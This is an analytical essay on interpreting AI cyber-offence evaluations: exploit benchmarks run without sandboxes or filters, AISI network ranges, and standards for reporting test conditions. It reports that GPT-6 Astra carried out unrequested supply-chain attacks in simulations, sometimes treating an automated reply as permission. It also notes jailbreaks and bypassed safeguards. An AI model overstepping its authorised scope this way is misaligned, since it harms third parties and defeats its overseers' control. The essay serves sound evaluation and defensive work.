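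No model faced the sandbox, so the rise from under 1% to 72.4% in one generation is evidence of improvement, though only at this task. Alderson relied on this comparison when he argued that "the trajectory is what matters".

Giving two models the same test does not guarantee a fair comparison. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026), a paper on measuring how often attacks on AI models succeed, argues that using the same procedure is neither necessary nor sufficient for a valid comparison. In Lee and Brumley's V8 tests, without coaching during the run, Gemini 3.1 Pro gained control inside the heap sandbox on 16 flaws and GPT-5.5 on 13. With the same automatic coaching for both, Gemini fell to 8 and GPT-5.5 rose to 22. Part of Gemini's drop came from connection failures that ended runs early. Even so, a tester who used only one set-up could have named either model as the better one,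 depending on which set-up it was.

Comparisons over time may also overstate the risk. Anthropic still tests new models on the same Firefox flaws, and those models may have been trained on its published account of Opus 4.6's exploit.

Without the other steps, the result is not a valid measure of the rate of real attacks. It fails two requirements listed in *Measurement Without Validity* (2026). The first is content validity, which means that a test covers the whole of what it claims to measure and not only a part that is easy to measure. The second is predictive validity, which means that the score predicts performance in real use. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) adds the related idea of ecological validity, the relevance of a test to real-world settings. A test of a browser engine without its browser does poorly on that as well.

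To establish predictive validity, researchers would need to compare test scores with actual attacks. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) left this kind of check out of its review because there was no accepted standard for measuring qualities such as an AI's awareness of its situation. The check is easier in principle for security, because a browser compromise is a definite event that researchers could count. In practice, many victims never find out, and investigators often can't tell whether an AI wrote the exploit.

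Even if the test included a sandbox escape, the score would not show how often real attacks would succeed. Lee and Brumley warn against reading their own results that way, although their test keeps V8's defences on. They do not measure whether an exploit works on a slightly different version of the browser, or whether an attacker can turn it into something useful that security software doesn't catch. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes exploiting a flaw as one stage of an attack that also includes choosing a target, keeping access to it and, for example, stealing data.

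The Firefox test is a good demonstration of a skill, which is how Anthropic presented it, though it is a poor estimate of real attacks. *The Benchmark Trap* concludes that many benchmarks are "largely useless" because they lack evidence of construct validity, meaning evidence that they measure what they are meant to measure. That conclusion is too harsh for the Firefox test.

### Which targets, and which attackers?

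The Firefox result overstates the risk most for someone who runs an up-to-date browser with all its defences on. Mozilla had already fixed the flaws used in the test, so the 72% in the chain formula should be close to zero for this person unless the attacker has a new flaw. The attacker also needs a way to escape the sandbox.

The result is much closer to the real risk when the software also ships without the defence missing from the test, as in Hacktron's Discord experiment and Mythos Preview's attack on FreeBSD. V8 also runs without a browser sandbox in Node.js, which many websites use to run JavaScript on their servers. But those servers mostly run their owners' code, so an attacker would first need a way to get malicious code into the engine. Even when the test matches the target's defences, the attacker still has to reach the target.

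A test can also understate what attackers could do, even with defences removed. Wang and colleagues list several reasons in their discussion of ExploitGym. They gave each model one attempt per task with a time limit, used a single set of instructions and supplied no specialised tools for building exploits. An attacker could relax any of these limits.

An attacker could also use several models. Mythos Preview, the best single model, exploited 157 flaws in the two-hour runs. Between them, the seven models exploited 190 different flaws in those runs, and adding the six-hour runs of two Claude models raises the total to 239. That is 52% more than Mythos Preview exploited in two hours, still without human help. Wang and colleagues add that skilled attackers could complete an agent's unfinished exploit themselves.

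Strict grading also lowers scores, because Lee and Brumley gave no credit for an exploit that worked in only some of their three checks. A criminal who sends a malicious page to a million people could do a lot of damage with an exploit that works on a third of them.

The most serious understatement occurs when an attacker gets the missing step from somewhere else. If the attacker already has a sandbox escape, the 100% row of the example applies, and the shell result is a fair guide to the whole attack. Governments and spyware companies are the most likely to have one. Alderson writes that full exploit chains sell for millions of dollars on the grey market, which puts them out of reach for most criminals.

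It is less clear how much an AI adds for such a buyer. Anyone who can afford a sandbox escape can probably also afford an engine exploit, for which Google has long paid smaller bounties. The AI would save this attacker time and money, and could quickly replace an engine exploit that a browser update had broken. That could mean more attacks by groups already capable of them, but the AI would not get a criminal without an escape past the sandbox.

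### The early-warning argument

A shell test is a poor estimate of real attacks, but it can still give early warning, which is the main reason to run one. In March, Ben Asher and colleagues called Opus 4.6's two exploits "an important early warning sign" because they thought the model was getting much closer to writing full chains.

Opus 4.6 would probably have scored zero on a test of full chains, the same as the five weaker Claude models that failed even in the shell. A model that is one step short gets the same zero on such a test as a model that can't begin. Removing the sandbox let the researchers see a difference between these models while there was still time to prepare for the next one. It also isolated the skill they wanted to study, because when a model fails against a complete browser, it can be hard to tell which barrier stopped it.

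So far, events have supported the warning. Within about a month, Anthropic announced a full chain that its researchers had built with Mythos Preview, and in September OpenAI announced one by GPT-6 Astra. Both claims come mainly from the companies that made the models, and one successful forecast is limited evidence that a method works. But people who dismissed the March result because the sandbox was off would have been badly prepared for these announcements.

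It is also risky to wait until experts think the missing step is feasible. Lee and Brumley describe cases in which experienced exploit researchers expected much less from a flaw than Mythos Preview achieved with it. In one case, the model used a route that Lee and the person who wrote an earlier exploit for the same flaw had discussed and rejected as too complex to carry out reliably.

Critics can reply that an early warning doesn't require switching off any defences. GPT-5.5 earned credit for partial progress on Lee and Brumley's ladder with V8's defences on, even though it never ran its own code in the main test. They call the gap between Mythos Preview and the publicly available models a "forward indicator" of what public models will be able to do, which gives a similar warning without the misleading headline.

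Partial credit is harder to build than a secret-file test, which works for almost any program. Lee and Brumley added roughly 1,000 lines of code to V8's shell to check the steps. Their check for code execution relies on details specific to V8, so another engine would need its own version.

Removing the sandbox may also remove the hardest step of the attack. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025) recommends focusing tests on bottlenecks, the stages of an attack that give attackers the most trouble. Its analysis drew on more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks. If escaping the sandbox is the bottleneck in a browser attack, as the bounties suggest, a shell test targets the wrong stage.

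However, escaping the sandbox may not be as hard for an AI. Mozilla says the flaws that allow an escape are "notoriously difficult to find with fuzzing" and that AI analysis covers this part of the browser much more thoroughly. Models might therefore catch up faster at escaping the sandbox, which used to be users' best protection.

Getting better at one step also does not necessarily help with the next. Coaching helped GPT-5.5 inside the heap sandbox, but the number of flaws on which it gained access outside the sandbox fell from two to one. With coaching, Mythos Preview gained access outside the sandbox on 27 flaws, up from 21, but the number on which it ran its own code fell slightly. Both declines are small enough to be chance, but there is no sign that the gains at earlier steps carried through to a finished exploit.

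The early-warning argument would be much stronger if scores on engine exploits and scores on sandbox escapes rose together across many models. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) runs a similar check on 56 benchmarks to see whether those that claim to measure similar things agree with one another and differ from those that claim to measure something else.

ExploitGym allows a rough version of this, with its kernel tasks standing in for the sandbox escape. With the switchable defences off, GPT-5.4 exploited 15 V8 flaws and one kernel flaw, and GPT-5.5 exploited 27 V8 flaws and 22 kernel flaws. The V8 exploits came first, as the early-warning argument predicts, but their number was a poor guide to how many kernel exploits would follow. From GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, the V8 total less than doubled, while the kernel total rose 22-fold. Mythos Preview, the best model on V8, exploited only about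 half as many kernel flaws as GPT-5.5.

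## What changes when the model's safeguards or the human defenders are missing?

ExploitGym's main runs left out both the AI providers' filters and the target's defences, so they don't show what someone with an ordinary account could obtain. Tests of attacks on whole company networks usually leave out the security staff too.

### Why evaluators switch the filters off

Wang and colleagues tested the models without filters to find out what they could do. If a filter stops an attempt, nobody can tell whether the model would have finished the exploit. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, also switches filters off, and OpenAI says the purpose is "to measure underlying capability".

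That capability matters in practice because some people will use the model without its filters or find a way past them. AISI bypassed the safeguards of every system it tested, according to Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body* (December 2025). But the time its testers needed to find a universal jailbreak, a general method of defeating a model's safety rules, had risen from minutes to several hours. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

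Other people might get hold of the model's weights, the numbers that training produces. Anyone who has the weights and enough computing power can run the model. The filters run on the provider's computers, so a thief who copied the weights would not get the filters.

Anyone can download an open-weight model, so attackers don't need to steal one. In July 2026, AISI found that two recent open-weight models did about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. A test of a closed model with its filters off may therefore show roughly what open-weight models will be able to do a few months later. But AISI warned that its comparison doesn't predict whether open-weight models will repeat the large recent jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

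Some customers also have the provider's permission to work without filters. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber and Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program switch the filters off for approved security research, and Wang and colleagues ran ExploitGym under both programmes. A test without filters shows what the model can do for these customers, and for a criminal who breaks into one of their accounts.

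### From 120 exploits to none

Wang and colleagues reran GPT-5.5 with OpenAI's default filters on, as they are for most people's accounts. In 88.2% of cases, the filters stopped the agent before it used any tools. In the remaining cases, the agent got an average of 4.4 requests through to the model. It was still examining the target when it stopped and had made no progress towards an exploit. GPT-5.5's successful exploits had taken an average of about 257 requests.

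GPT-5.5 exploited 120 flaws with the filters and the target's defences off. Switching on the defences cut this to 21, while switching on the filters cut it to none. But a filter affects only people who have to send their requests through it, while address randomisation hinders every attacker, including one with a stolen model or no model at all, so the lower count doesn't make filters the better protection.

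Zero exploits is also probably too low an estimate for a determined user. Wang and colleagues used their standard instructions, which stated the objective, and did not report any attempt to evade the filters, so their result applies to a customer who asks plainly. With the same time limit, someone who tried to evade the filters might have produced anywhere from no exploits to roughly 120. The comparison also covers only OpenAI's filters, so it doesn't show how well Anthropic's or Google's would have worked.

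In the paper's main runs, "safeguards disabled" means only that the filters were off. The models kept the refusals they had learned in training, and GPT-5.4 declined 36 tasks on safety grounds while GLM-5.1 declined 23. These refusals count as failures, so they lower the models' scores, though probably not by much. GPT-5.4 exploited the flaw in 54 of the 862 tasks it did not refuse, or about 6%, and at that rate it would have succeeded on about two of the 36 it refused. GLM-5.1 exploited only four flaws, so its expected gain is well under one.

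Safeguards may also differ among ordinary users. OpenAI writes in *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* that it trained the model to refuse a wider range of requests from users it has flagged as potentially high-risk. A test with one ordinary account could therefore overstate or understate how much the model would help an attacker using another.

### Networks with nobody watching

AISI tests attacks on whole networks in cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks with flaws to find and exploit. One range, called The Last Ones, imitates a company network. A complete attack takes 32 steps, from first looking around to taking over the whole network, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to finish it.

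AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026, reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the range. It finished in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. In May, a newer checkpoint (saved version) of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. GPT-5.5 finished in 3 of 10.

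The rise from three to six is weak evidence of improvement on its own. If the two versions were equally good, chance would still put the newer one at least that far ahead nearly one time in five. Better evidence comes from another range, Cooling Tower, which imitates an industrial control system. The newer version finished it in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before. The April version had got stuck in the ordinary office computing part of the range, so its failure was little evidence of whether it could attack industrial equipment.

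In April, AISI wrote that the ranges had no active defenders or defensive tooling, and that a model was not penalized for actions that would set off alarms. It concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them, but AISI could not say whether the model could attack well-defended ones.

An alert security team could matter a lot in a long attack. As an invented example, suppose each of the 32 steps has a 5% chance of alerting someone who then shuts the attack down. The attack would have about a 19% chance (0.95³²) of getting through all 32 steps unnoticed. A model that finishes 60% of its attempts on an unwatched network would then finish about 12% on a watched one.

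Real alarms don't go off independently at a fixed rate, and a model that knew it had to be quiet might set off fewer of them. The model had no reason to be quiet on AISI's ranges, so neither a noisy attack nor a successful one there settles whether it can be stealthy.

### Zero Energy

AISI said in April that it would build ranges with active monitoring and real-time responses to attacks, but its ranges still had no defenders in July. In December it reported on a much harder range, Zero Energy, which added some of what had been missing. The range imitates a company doing sensitive commercial research, and the attacker's aim is to gain administrative control of the research department's Windows systems.

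| Condition | The Last Ones | Zero Energy |
|---|---|---|
| Route for the attacker | Planted by AISI | None planted |
| Automated protection on the computers | No | Yes |
| Security team | No | No |
| Starting point | Inside the network | Further inside than AISI intended |

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both Astra models solved the range in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. AISI had disabled the models' cyber safeguards, so, it noted, the results don't reflect how the models perform in public use. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra, with one further run cut short by a technical fault. Mathur also calls Zero Energy a "weakly defended company network", which is AISI's description of The Last Ones.

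Twelve successes in a row are strong evidence that GPT-6.2 Astra can reliably break into this network. All twelve were against the same network, though, so they don't show how many other networks it could break into.

Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the range had endpoint protection, software that watches each computer for malicious activity. But it had no security team, and neither people nor AI responded to incidents, so nobody acted on any warnings from the software. A set of Windows protections that includes Credential Guard, which shields stored login secrets, was also off because it didn't work well with the simulated computers. This could matter a good deal because attackers often use stolen login secrets to move between computers.

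A misconfigured router also gave the models a head start that AISI had not planned. They could reach protected internal services without first breaking into the computers on the edge of the network, although they still had no login credentials. The test therefore left out much of the work of getting into the network. If GPT-5.6 Sol had the same head start, as seems likely, the misconfiguration doesn't explain the difference between the models. AISI plans to fix the misconfiguration and to test attacks from outside and inside the network separately.

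The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes AISI as saying the results "should be read as a floor, not a ceiling". This is reasonable as a statement about the models' skill, because a larger budget, better tools or a human guide could all have helped them. But it would be wrong to apply it to the danger to a well-defended company, because the head start and the lack of a security team made the attack easier than it would be against such a company.

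The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped AISI review the range's security. Its deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, said the results did not prove that AI could reliably compromise any hardened organisation, and were not evidence that a model "could evade a capable security operations team". But he also noted in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

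The length of an attack also affects whether defenders would notice it. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. (The Jakarta Post's figure of just over five hours for GPT-6.2 Astra presumably describes a single fast run.) A team that monitors its network around the clock would have many chances to notice a 15-hour attack. A company whose only security specialist goes home on Friday evening might not learn of it until Monday. For that company, a test without defenders is fairly realistic, at least once the attacker is inside.

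### Attacks that nobody asked for

A test can also show whether a model will attack something without being told to. Before GPT-6 Astra's release, AISI gave the model a security test to complete and checked whether it attempted supply-chain attacks on software outside the test. In a supply-chain attack, the attacker tampers with software that other people use, in order to reach their computers.

Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 in none. The first two percentages are consistent with 14 and 3 attacks in 48 runs each. If those were the counts and the runs were independent, chance alone would put Astra that far ahead of Sol less than 1% of the time.

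AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) explains that the institute turned off Astra's cyber classifiers, the filters meant to block this kind of activity, to see what the model would attempt if nothing intervened. Language models simulated the whole scenario, so Astra never touched a real system. This was a sensible precaution because the conditions of a test can themselves create risk. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that some tests with reduced safeguards that year had reached real organisations' systems.

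Turning off the filters means something different here than in ExploitGym, which measured skill. Wang and colleagues told the models to write exploits, and a filter would have hidden whether they could. Their result matters for misuse, where a person who wants an attack has to get around the safeguards. Nobody asked Astra for a supply-chain attack, so the result here is about what the model chooses to do, and a filter that blocks an attack after the model has decided on it doesn't change the decision.

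The 29.2% is therefore a fair measure of Astra's behaviour in these scenarios, but not of how often attacks would succeed with the filters on. If the classifiers caught, for example, nine out of ten such attacks, Astra would complete an attack in about 3% of runs. It would still attempt them just as often, and the people relying on it would depend on the filter to stop each attempt.

Trained refusals are different because they are part of how the model behaves. A tester who wants to measure skill would ideally remove them, since each refusal hides whether the model could have done the task. In a test of behaviour, a refusal is one of the results, and removing the training behind it would produce a different model. The right instructions also depend on what is being tested. Telling a model to succeed by any means is a reasonable way to find the limits of its skill, but it would spoil a test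 of whether the model respects limits without such pressure.

The 29.2% is also a limited measure of skill because language models simulated the targets. A completed attack shows that Astra took the steps of an attack and that they worked in the simulation, but they might have failed on real software.

Astra's instructions only partly explain the result. After AISI rewrote them to say that only the listed, local parts of the environment were in scope, Astra still occasionally carried out a complete attack on simulated internet targets. It often asked for permission first, which the other two models never did. It received an automated reply to use its best judgement, and sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

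This test had no human supervisor. One who read Astra's request and refused it might have prevented some of the attacks. But an automated reply is not an unrealistic condition, because companies often use AI agents so that nobody has to answer every question.

According to AISI, the main limitation is that Astra may have detected signs of a simulation and behaved differently. This could bias the rate in either direction. A model that detects such signs might behave more cautiously, or it might treat an attack on imaginary software as harmless. After reading the transcripts and considering earlier incidents, AISI judged it possible that Astra would attempt the same thing outside a simulation.

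OpenAI's own tests ranked the models in the opposite order. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, a post by the software security company Socket, quotes OpenAI's finding that Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time and Astra 0%. OpenAI's system card for Astra adds that Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for the more serious kinds of misbehaviour in a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks.

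Both sets of results can be correct, because how often a model oversteps depends on its situation. AISI's tests drew on earlier incidents, some of which involved supply-chain attacks. Astra may be better than Sol at keeping to a clearly marked target but worse at staying within bounds when it could finish the job through outside software. OpenAI's 0% is therefore not a good reason to dismiss AISI's 29.2%, and neither figure is a good estimate of how often Astra would overstep in ordinary use.

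## What should a report say about the conditions of a demonstration?

Many misreadings of exploit tests begin with a set-up detail that the report left out or put where few people would see it. Researchers and governments have published guidance on reporting AI tests. A company following some of this guidance would have to disclose that it had switched off a model's safeguards, but would not have to list the defences missing from the software under attack.

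### What the existing guidance covers

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets out 28 criteria for how AI companies' published model reports should describe benchmark tests of chemical and biological capabilities. A company gets half credit on a criterion for meeting a minimum and full credit for meeting a stricter version. Credit depends only on the reporting, so a badly designed test can earn full credit if the report gives readers enough information to see its flaws.

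Several criteria concern the conditions of the test. The company must identify the model version it tested and state whether that was the version it released. It must list the safeguards that were active and describe any attempts to get around them. It must explain how it got the model to perform, including which tools the model could use and, for an agent, at least an outline of the environment it worked in. It must also give results under different conditions, such as with more or fewer safeguards, or state that it did no such tests.

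STREAM covers removed model safeguards thoroughly but has no criterion for a target's defences, presumably because virology questions don't involve a target.

This gap is easy to miss because "mitigations" has two meanings. McCaslin and colleagues use the word for model safeguards, but security writers also use it for defences such as stack canaries. If a cyber report included the statement "we disabled mitigations", readers could not tell whether the testers had switched off a filter on the model or address randomisation in the browser.

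McCaslin and colleagues think extending the standard to cybersecurity would be "relatively straightforward", and most of it does carry over. For full credit, a company already has to note any major limitation on a test's relevance to the threat, such as a difference between the capability it measured and the one that matters in the real world. This requirement can fairly be read to cover a missing process sandbox, but the company decides which limitations are major and can get half credit without noting them. A separate criterion for the target's defences would leave less room for judgement.

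STREAM also counts a detail only if it appears in the report under assessment, so information the company has published only elsewhere gets no credit. Under this rule, Anthropic would get credit for disclosing the missing sandbox in the Mythos Preview system card. It would also get credit for the footnote in the launch post, because the rule doesn't distinguish between main text and footnotes, so STREAM would not have prevented the confusion that the footnote caused.

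Government guidance is more general. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) advises outside evaluators on behalf of ten members, including the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union. It says evaluators should define exactly what they are measuring and "acknowledge any excluded aspects", which could again cover a missing sandbox. If they adjust the set-up between runs, they should record what they changed, why, and how it affected the results.

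The network's advice does not cover interpreting results or testing safeguards. It also omits most of what is specific to testing agents, including "sandbox configuration", and refers evaluators to other texts, such as an example protocol by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models. "Sandbox" here probably means the container in which the evaluation runs. An evaluator could follow detailed advice on configuring that container and still not report that the target lacked its own sandbox.

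It also recommends a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the agency published the draft in January 2026 and invited comments until the end of March. The draft is voluntary guidance on testing language models and agents, and one of its three parts covers analysing and reporting results.

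Companies can sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science notes that the code requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. External validity means that the test's results also hold in real conditions. A company could hardly argue that they do for the Firefox shell without discussing the sandbox. But the requirement applies to the test itself, and a company might satisfy it without publishing a list of defences.

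### How much developers report

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) uses the STREAM standard to assess the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three researchers had helped to write the standard, and they sent their draft assessments to the companies for comment.

Of the 23 criteria in their summary, 16 were at least partly met by at least one report, and 8 of those were fully met. No report met the other seven, which include a full description of how the testers got the model to perform. These totals overstate how well each company reported, because they combine the best practice of all three. The o3 report at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria on one test and 8 of 22 on another. The Gemini report's best result on any test was 5 of 19.

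The three reports were among the most detailed of their time, so other companies probably disclosed less. But they date from the spring of 2025, before the STREAM checklist existed, and practice may have improved since.

One of Reed and colleagues' examples shows how an easier version of a test can hide progress. OpenAI gave o3 and the older o1 a virology test that required choosing the one correct answer, and both scored 59%. The test's designers later recommended a harder version that requires identifying every correct answer. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI had disclosed the format it used, but readers could not have known that the format might be hiding a difference. Similarly, the results of the two best models in ExploitGym were closer with the target's defences off than with them on.

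*EVALUATION CARDS* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) covers more than 100,000 published AI test results for 5,816 models. In 96.5% of its entries, at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test was missing, such as the form of the prompt or the limit on the length of the answer. Where both a developer and an outside party had reported results, the outside parties had filled in 16.6% of these settings and the developers none.

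Reuel and colleagues drew on shared databases, so some of the missing settings may appear in the companies' own documents. Their check also covers only how the testers prompted and ran the model. A report on an exploit test could pass the check without mentioning that the target had no sandbox.

### Ten things to report

The following list adapts these standards to exploit tests and adds items that would have prevented misreadings of the 2026 demonstrations.

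| What to report | Error it prevents |
|---|---|
| Software version and build | Mistaking a bare engine, a developers' build or an old release for the current product |
| Each defence, as on, off or absent as shipped | Crediting the exploit with beating a barrier that wasn't there |
| Starting material, such as a known flaw, a crash, the fix or the source code | Crediting the model with finding what the testers gave it |
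| Exact success criterion | Counting a crash or partial control as a takeover |
| Number of flaws, trials and attempts | Reading a share of trials as a share of flaws |
| Time and money, both the limit and the amount used | Mistaking a small budget for a lack of skill |
| Human help before and during the run | Assuming that a beginner could get the same result |
| Model safeguards | Assuming that any customer could, or could not, get the exploit |
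| Defenders and monitoring | Assuming that an attack would go unnoticed in a real company |
| Results with the defences restored, or a statement that nobody tried | Guessing how many exploits would still work |

A version number is rarely enough to identify the target. Lee and Brumley supply nine builds for each V8 flaw, five with the flaw and four with the fix, and some contain debugging tools that ordinary copies of Chrome lack. They also lock the versions of all the other software that goes into each build. Otherwise, an exploit that works today might fail next year because somebody updated a library, and a later tester could wrongly conclude that the original claim was false.

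A report should label each defence as on, removed by the testers, or absent from the product. Anthropic removed Firefox's process sandbox for its test, for example, whereas FreeBSD lacked kernel address randomisation to begin with. Only removing a defence makes the test easier than a real attack. The report should separately note any defence that was on but didn't cover the flawed code, as happened with FreeBSD's stack canaries.

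General descriptions are a poor substitute for the labels. Wijayadi and colleagues write that they compiled their programs "under realistic deployment configurations". Many people who read only the description of the tasks would take this to include standard defences such as stack canaries. The full paper makes clear that the researchers added those defences only for the later test in which Codex's successes fell from 20 to 2.

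The material an agent starts with can change its score considerably. In one of Wijayadi and colleagues' experiments, Codex exploited two of 20 programs (10%) when it had only the vulnerable version, and five (25%) when it also had the fixed version. With so few programs, the true effect could be much smaller or larger. Lee and Brumley set a good example by stating that their agents receive the flaw's identifier, a short description, and the developers' fix, but no existing exploit.

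A success criterion should also specify what doesn't count as success. When Wijayadi and colleagues reviewed the agents' attempts, they gave no credit to an agent that had obtained the secret through the program's own command feature, because using a feature isn't exploiting a flaw. NIST suggests that evaluators review records of attempts for cheating and close loopholes in the tasks. If a report doesn't mention such a review, readers can't tell whether some of its exploits were shortcuts.

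A report should also state whether one exploit completed every step or the model earned credit for different steps with different attempts. An agent in Lee and Brumley's benchmark can submit as many attempts as it likes, and it keeps the credit for a step even if a later attempt fails to repeat it. This suits their purpose of finding out how far a model can get. But a model that has read memory with one submission and written to it with another may not yet have an exploit that does both.

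The number of attempts matters for the same reason. McCaslin and colleagues expect the average and the maximum to be the most informative in most cases. For an exploit test, the average shows how reliable the model is, and the maximum shows what a patient attacker might achieve. A report should also count the distinct flaws exploited, since the 181 successful trials in the Firefox test exploited only four.

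Testers measure effort in several ways, and the choice can favour one model over another. Lee and Brumley object to spending limits because models that reason at length, or whose providers charge more, run out sooner, and to time limits because some providers' services are slow on a given day. They point out that ExploitGym gave every model the same two hours, in which some took about eight times as many turns as others. Their own limit is 300 turns, but one turn can contain much more reasoning than another. The best a report can do is give both the limit and the turns, hours and dollars that the models used.

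Human help is easiest to overlook when it comes before the run. Someone who chooses a promising flaw or writes detailed instructions may have done much of the work before the model starts. In that case, "no human intervention" accurately describes the run but misleads readers about how much people contributed to the project.

A report should say when the model's safeguards were on, as well as when they were off. McCaslin and colleagues cite earlier criticism of companies that report only results with safeguards on, which can make a model look less dangerous than it would be once someone bypassed them. A company could truthfully have reported that GPT-5.5 scored zero on ExploitGym with OpenAI's filters on, and not mentioned the 120 exploits without them. This would have misled readers at least as badly as not disclosing that there was no sandbox. Reporting the number of refusals also helps,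 because a refusal and a failure look the same in the final score.

### The Firefox 147 test, item by item

Anthropic described its April test across the Mythos Preview system card and the launch post. The table compares those descriptions with the list.

| Item | What Anthropic disclosed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Version and build | Firefox 147's JavaScript shell, with a harness imitating the content process | Reported |
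| Defences | No process sandbox; other missing defences not named | Partly reported |
| Starting material | Crashes in 50 categories, found by Claude Opus 4.6 | Reported |
| Success criterion | Read a secret and copy it; half a point for partial control | Reported |
| Flaws, trials and attempts | 250 trials and four exploited flaws; number of trials in the second version unclear | Mostly reported |
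| Time and money | No figures with the result | Missing |
| Human help | A fixed benchmark, which suggests none during the trials | Left to inference |
| Model safeguards | Not stated with the result | Missing |
| Defenders and monitoring | None, as the target was a single program | Clear from the set-up |
| Defences restored | No such result, and no statement that nobody had tried | Missing |

This is a better record than one might expect from the dispute, and the critics took much of their case from it.

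The most serious gap is that the defences are unnamed. If address randomisation was off, Mythos Preview skipped a step that an attacker on the web would normally have to complete, but if it was on, the 181 exploits are more impressive than critics have acknowledged. One sentence would have been enough to clarify this, and there was little reason to keep it secret because the flaws already had fixes.

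Without the cost of the April trials, it is harder to tell which attackers could afford to run them. If each trial cost about $11, as the March attempts did, a petty criminal with access to the model could have afforded dozens. Few individuals could have afforded that many at a hundred times the price.

The state of the safeguards matters more now than it did in April, when only selected organisations could use Mythos Preview. Anthropic now runs the same test on models that it releases more widely, so a reader of a newer system card will want to know whether an ordinary customer could repeat the result.

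A short summary can't hold all ten items, but it can hold the ones that change the meaning of the number:

Claude Mythos Preview built working exploits for Firefox 147's JavaScript engine in 181 of 250 trials. The trials ran without the browser's process sandbox and some other defences, and the model started from crashes that an older model had found. Almost all of the exploits used the same two flaws, which Mozilla fixed in Firefox 148. Anthropic reported no test with the missing defences restored.

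The summary states the condition first, in the same sentence as the number, so anyone who quotes the whole sentence quotes the condition too. It gives a count of trials because readers who see only "72.4%" may guess what it is a percentage of. It leaves out the harness and the half points, which matter to specialists but wouldn't change most readers' understanding.

If a headline has room for either the test condition or the success rate, but not both, the condition is more useful. "AI exploits Firefox's engine with the sandbox off" would mislead far fewer people than "AI hacks Firefox 72% of the time".

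### Caveats get lost anyway

A sceptic could reply that careful wording is wasted because other people will drop it. This happened to the Firefox result in April, when an aggregator that Anthropic had no control over copied only the opening of a longer post.

One reason to state a demonstration's condition next to the number is that people who summarise in a hurry tend to copy from the first paragraph, the abstract or the table, and rarely from a footnote. If the condition is in the sentence they copy, they have to remove it deliberately, and anyone who looks up the original can see that they did.

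Even careful researchers can find it difficult to report conditions clearly. Wijayadi and colleagues say in a notice directly under their abstract that they disabled the model safeguards in the main experiments. But the abstract gives the 20% exploit rate without mentioning that the programs lacked standard defences. Readers have to infer this from a later clause, which gives 2 successes out of 20 "with standard binary hardening enabled". With hardly any more words, the abstract could have said that the agent exploited 20 of 100 programs built without standard defences, and 2 of those 20 after the researchers added them.

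A report can also state the condition in the name of the test. People will copy "Firefox 147" into comparison tables that have no room for an explanation, and "Firefox 147 shell, no sandbox" is still short enough for a column heading. The condition can go in chart titles too, because people often share charts as screenshots without the surrounding text.

### The cost of another run

Repeating a test with the defences restored takes time that a company about to release a model may not have. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that companies write these reports on tight commercial schedules, so under their approach a company that has tested only one set of conditions can get full credit without a second test if it says so and explains why, which takes a sentence or two.

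The model fees for a repeat are often modest, as the estimates for CyberBinGym and ExploitGym show. For a browser, engineering is likely to cost more, because a complete browser is harder to automate than a shell and the testers need a reliable way to tell whether an exploit escaped the sandbox. A company that has never built such a set-up may have to say before a release that it did not run the test.

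A report that gives a result "with defences on" should also say whether the testers reran finished exploits or had the model try again with the defences on. Opening the finished exploits in the full browser is quick, but almost all of them would fail, because the model had no reason to include a way past the sandbox when it wrote them for a target without one. This would show only that the sandbox stops attacks written to ignore it. To find out whether the model could deal with the sandbox, the testers have to restore it, tell the model, and let it try again, as ExploitGym and CyberBinGym did with the defences in their tests.

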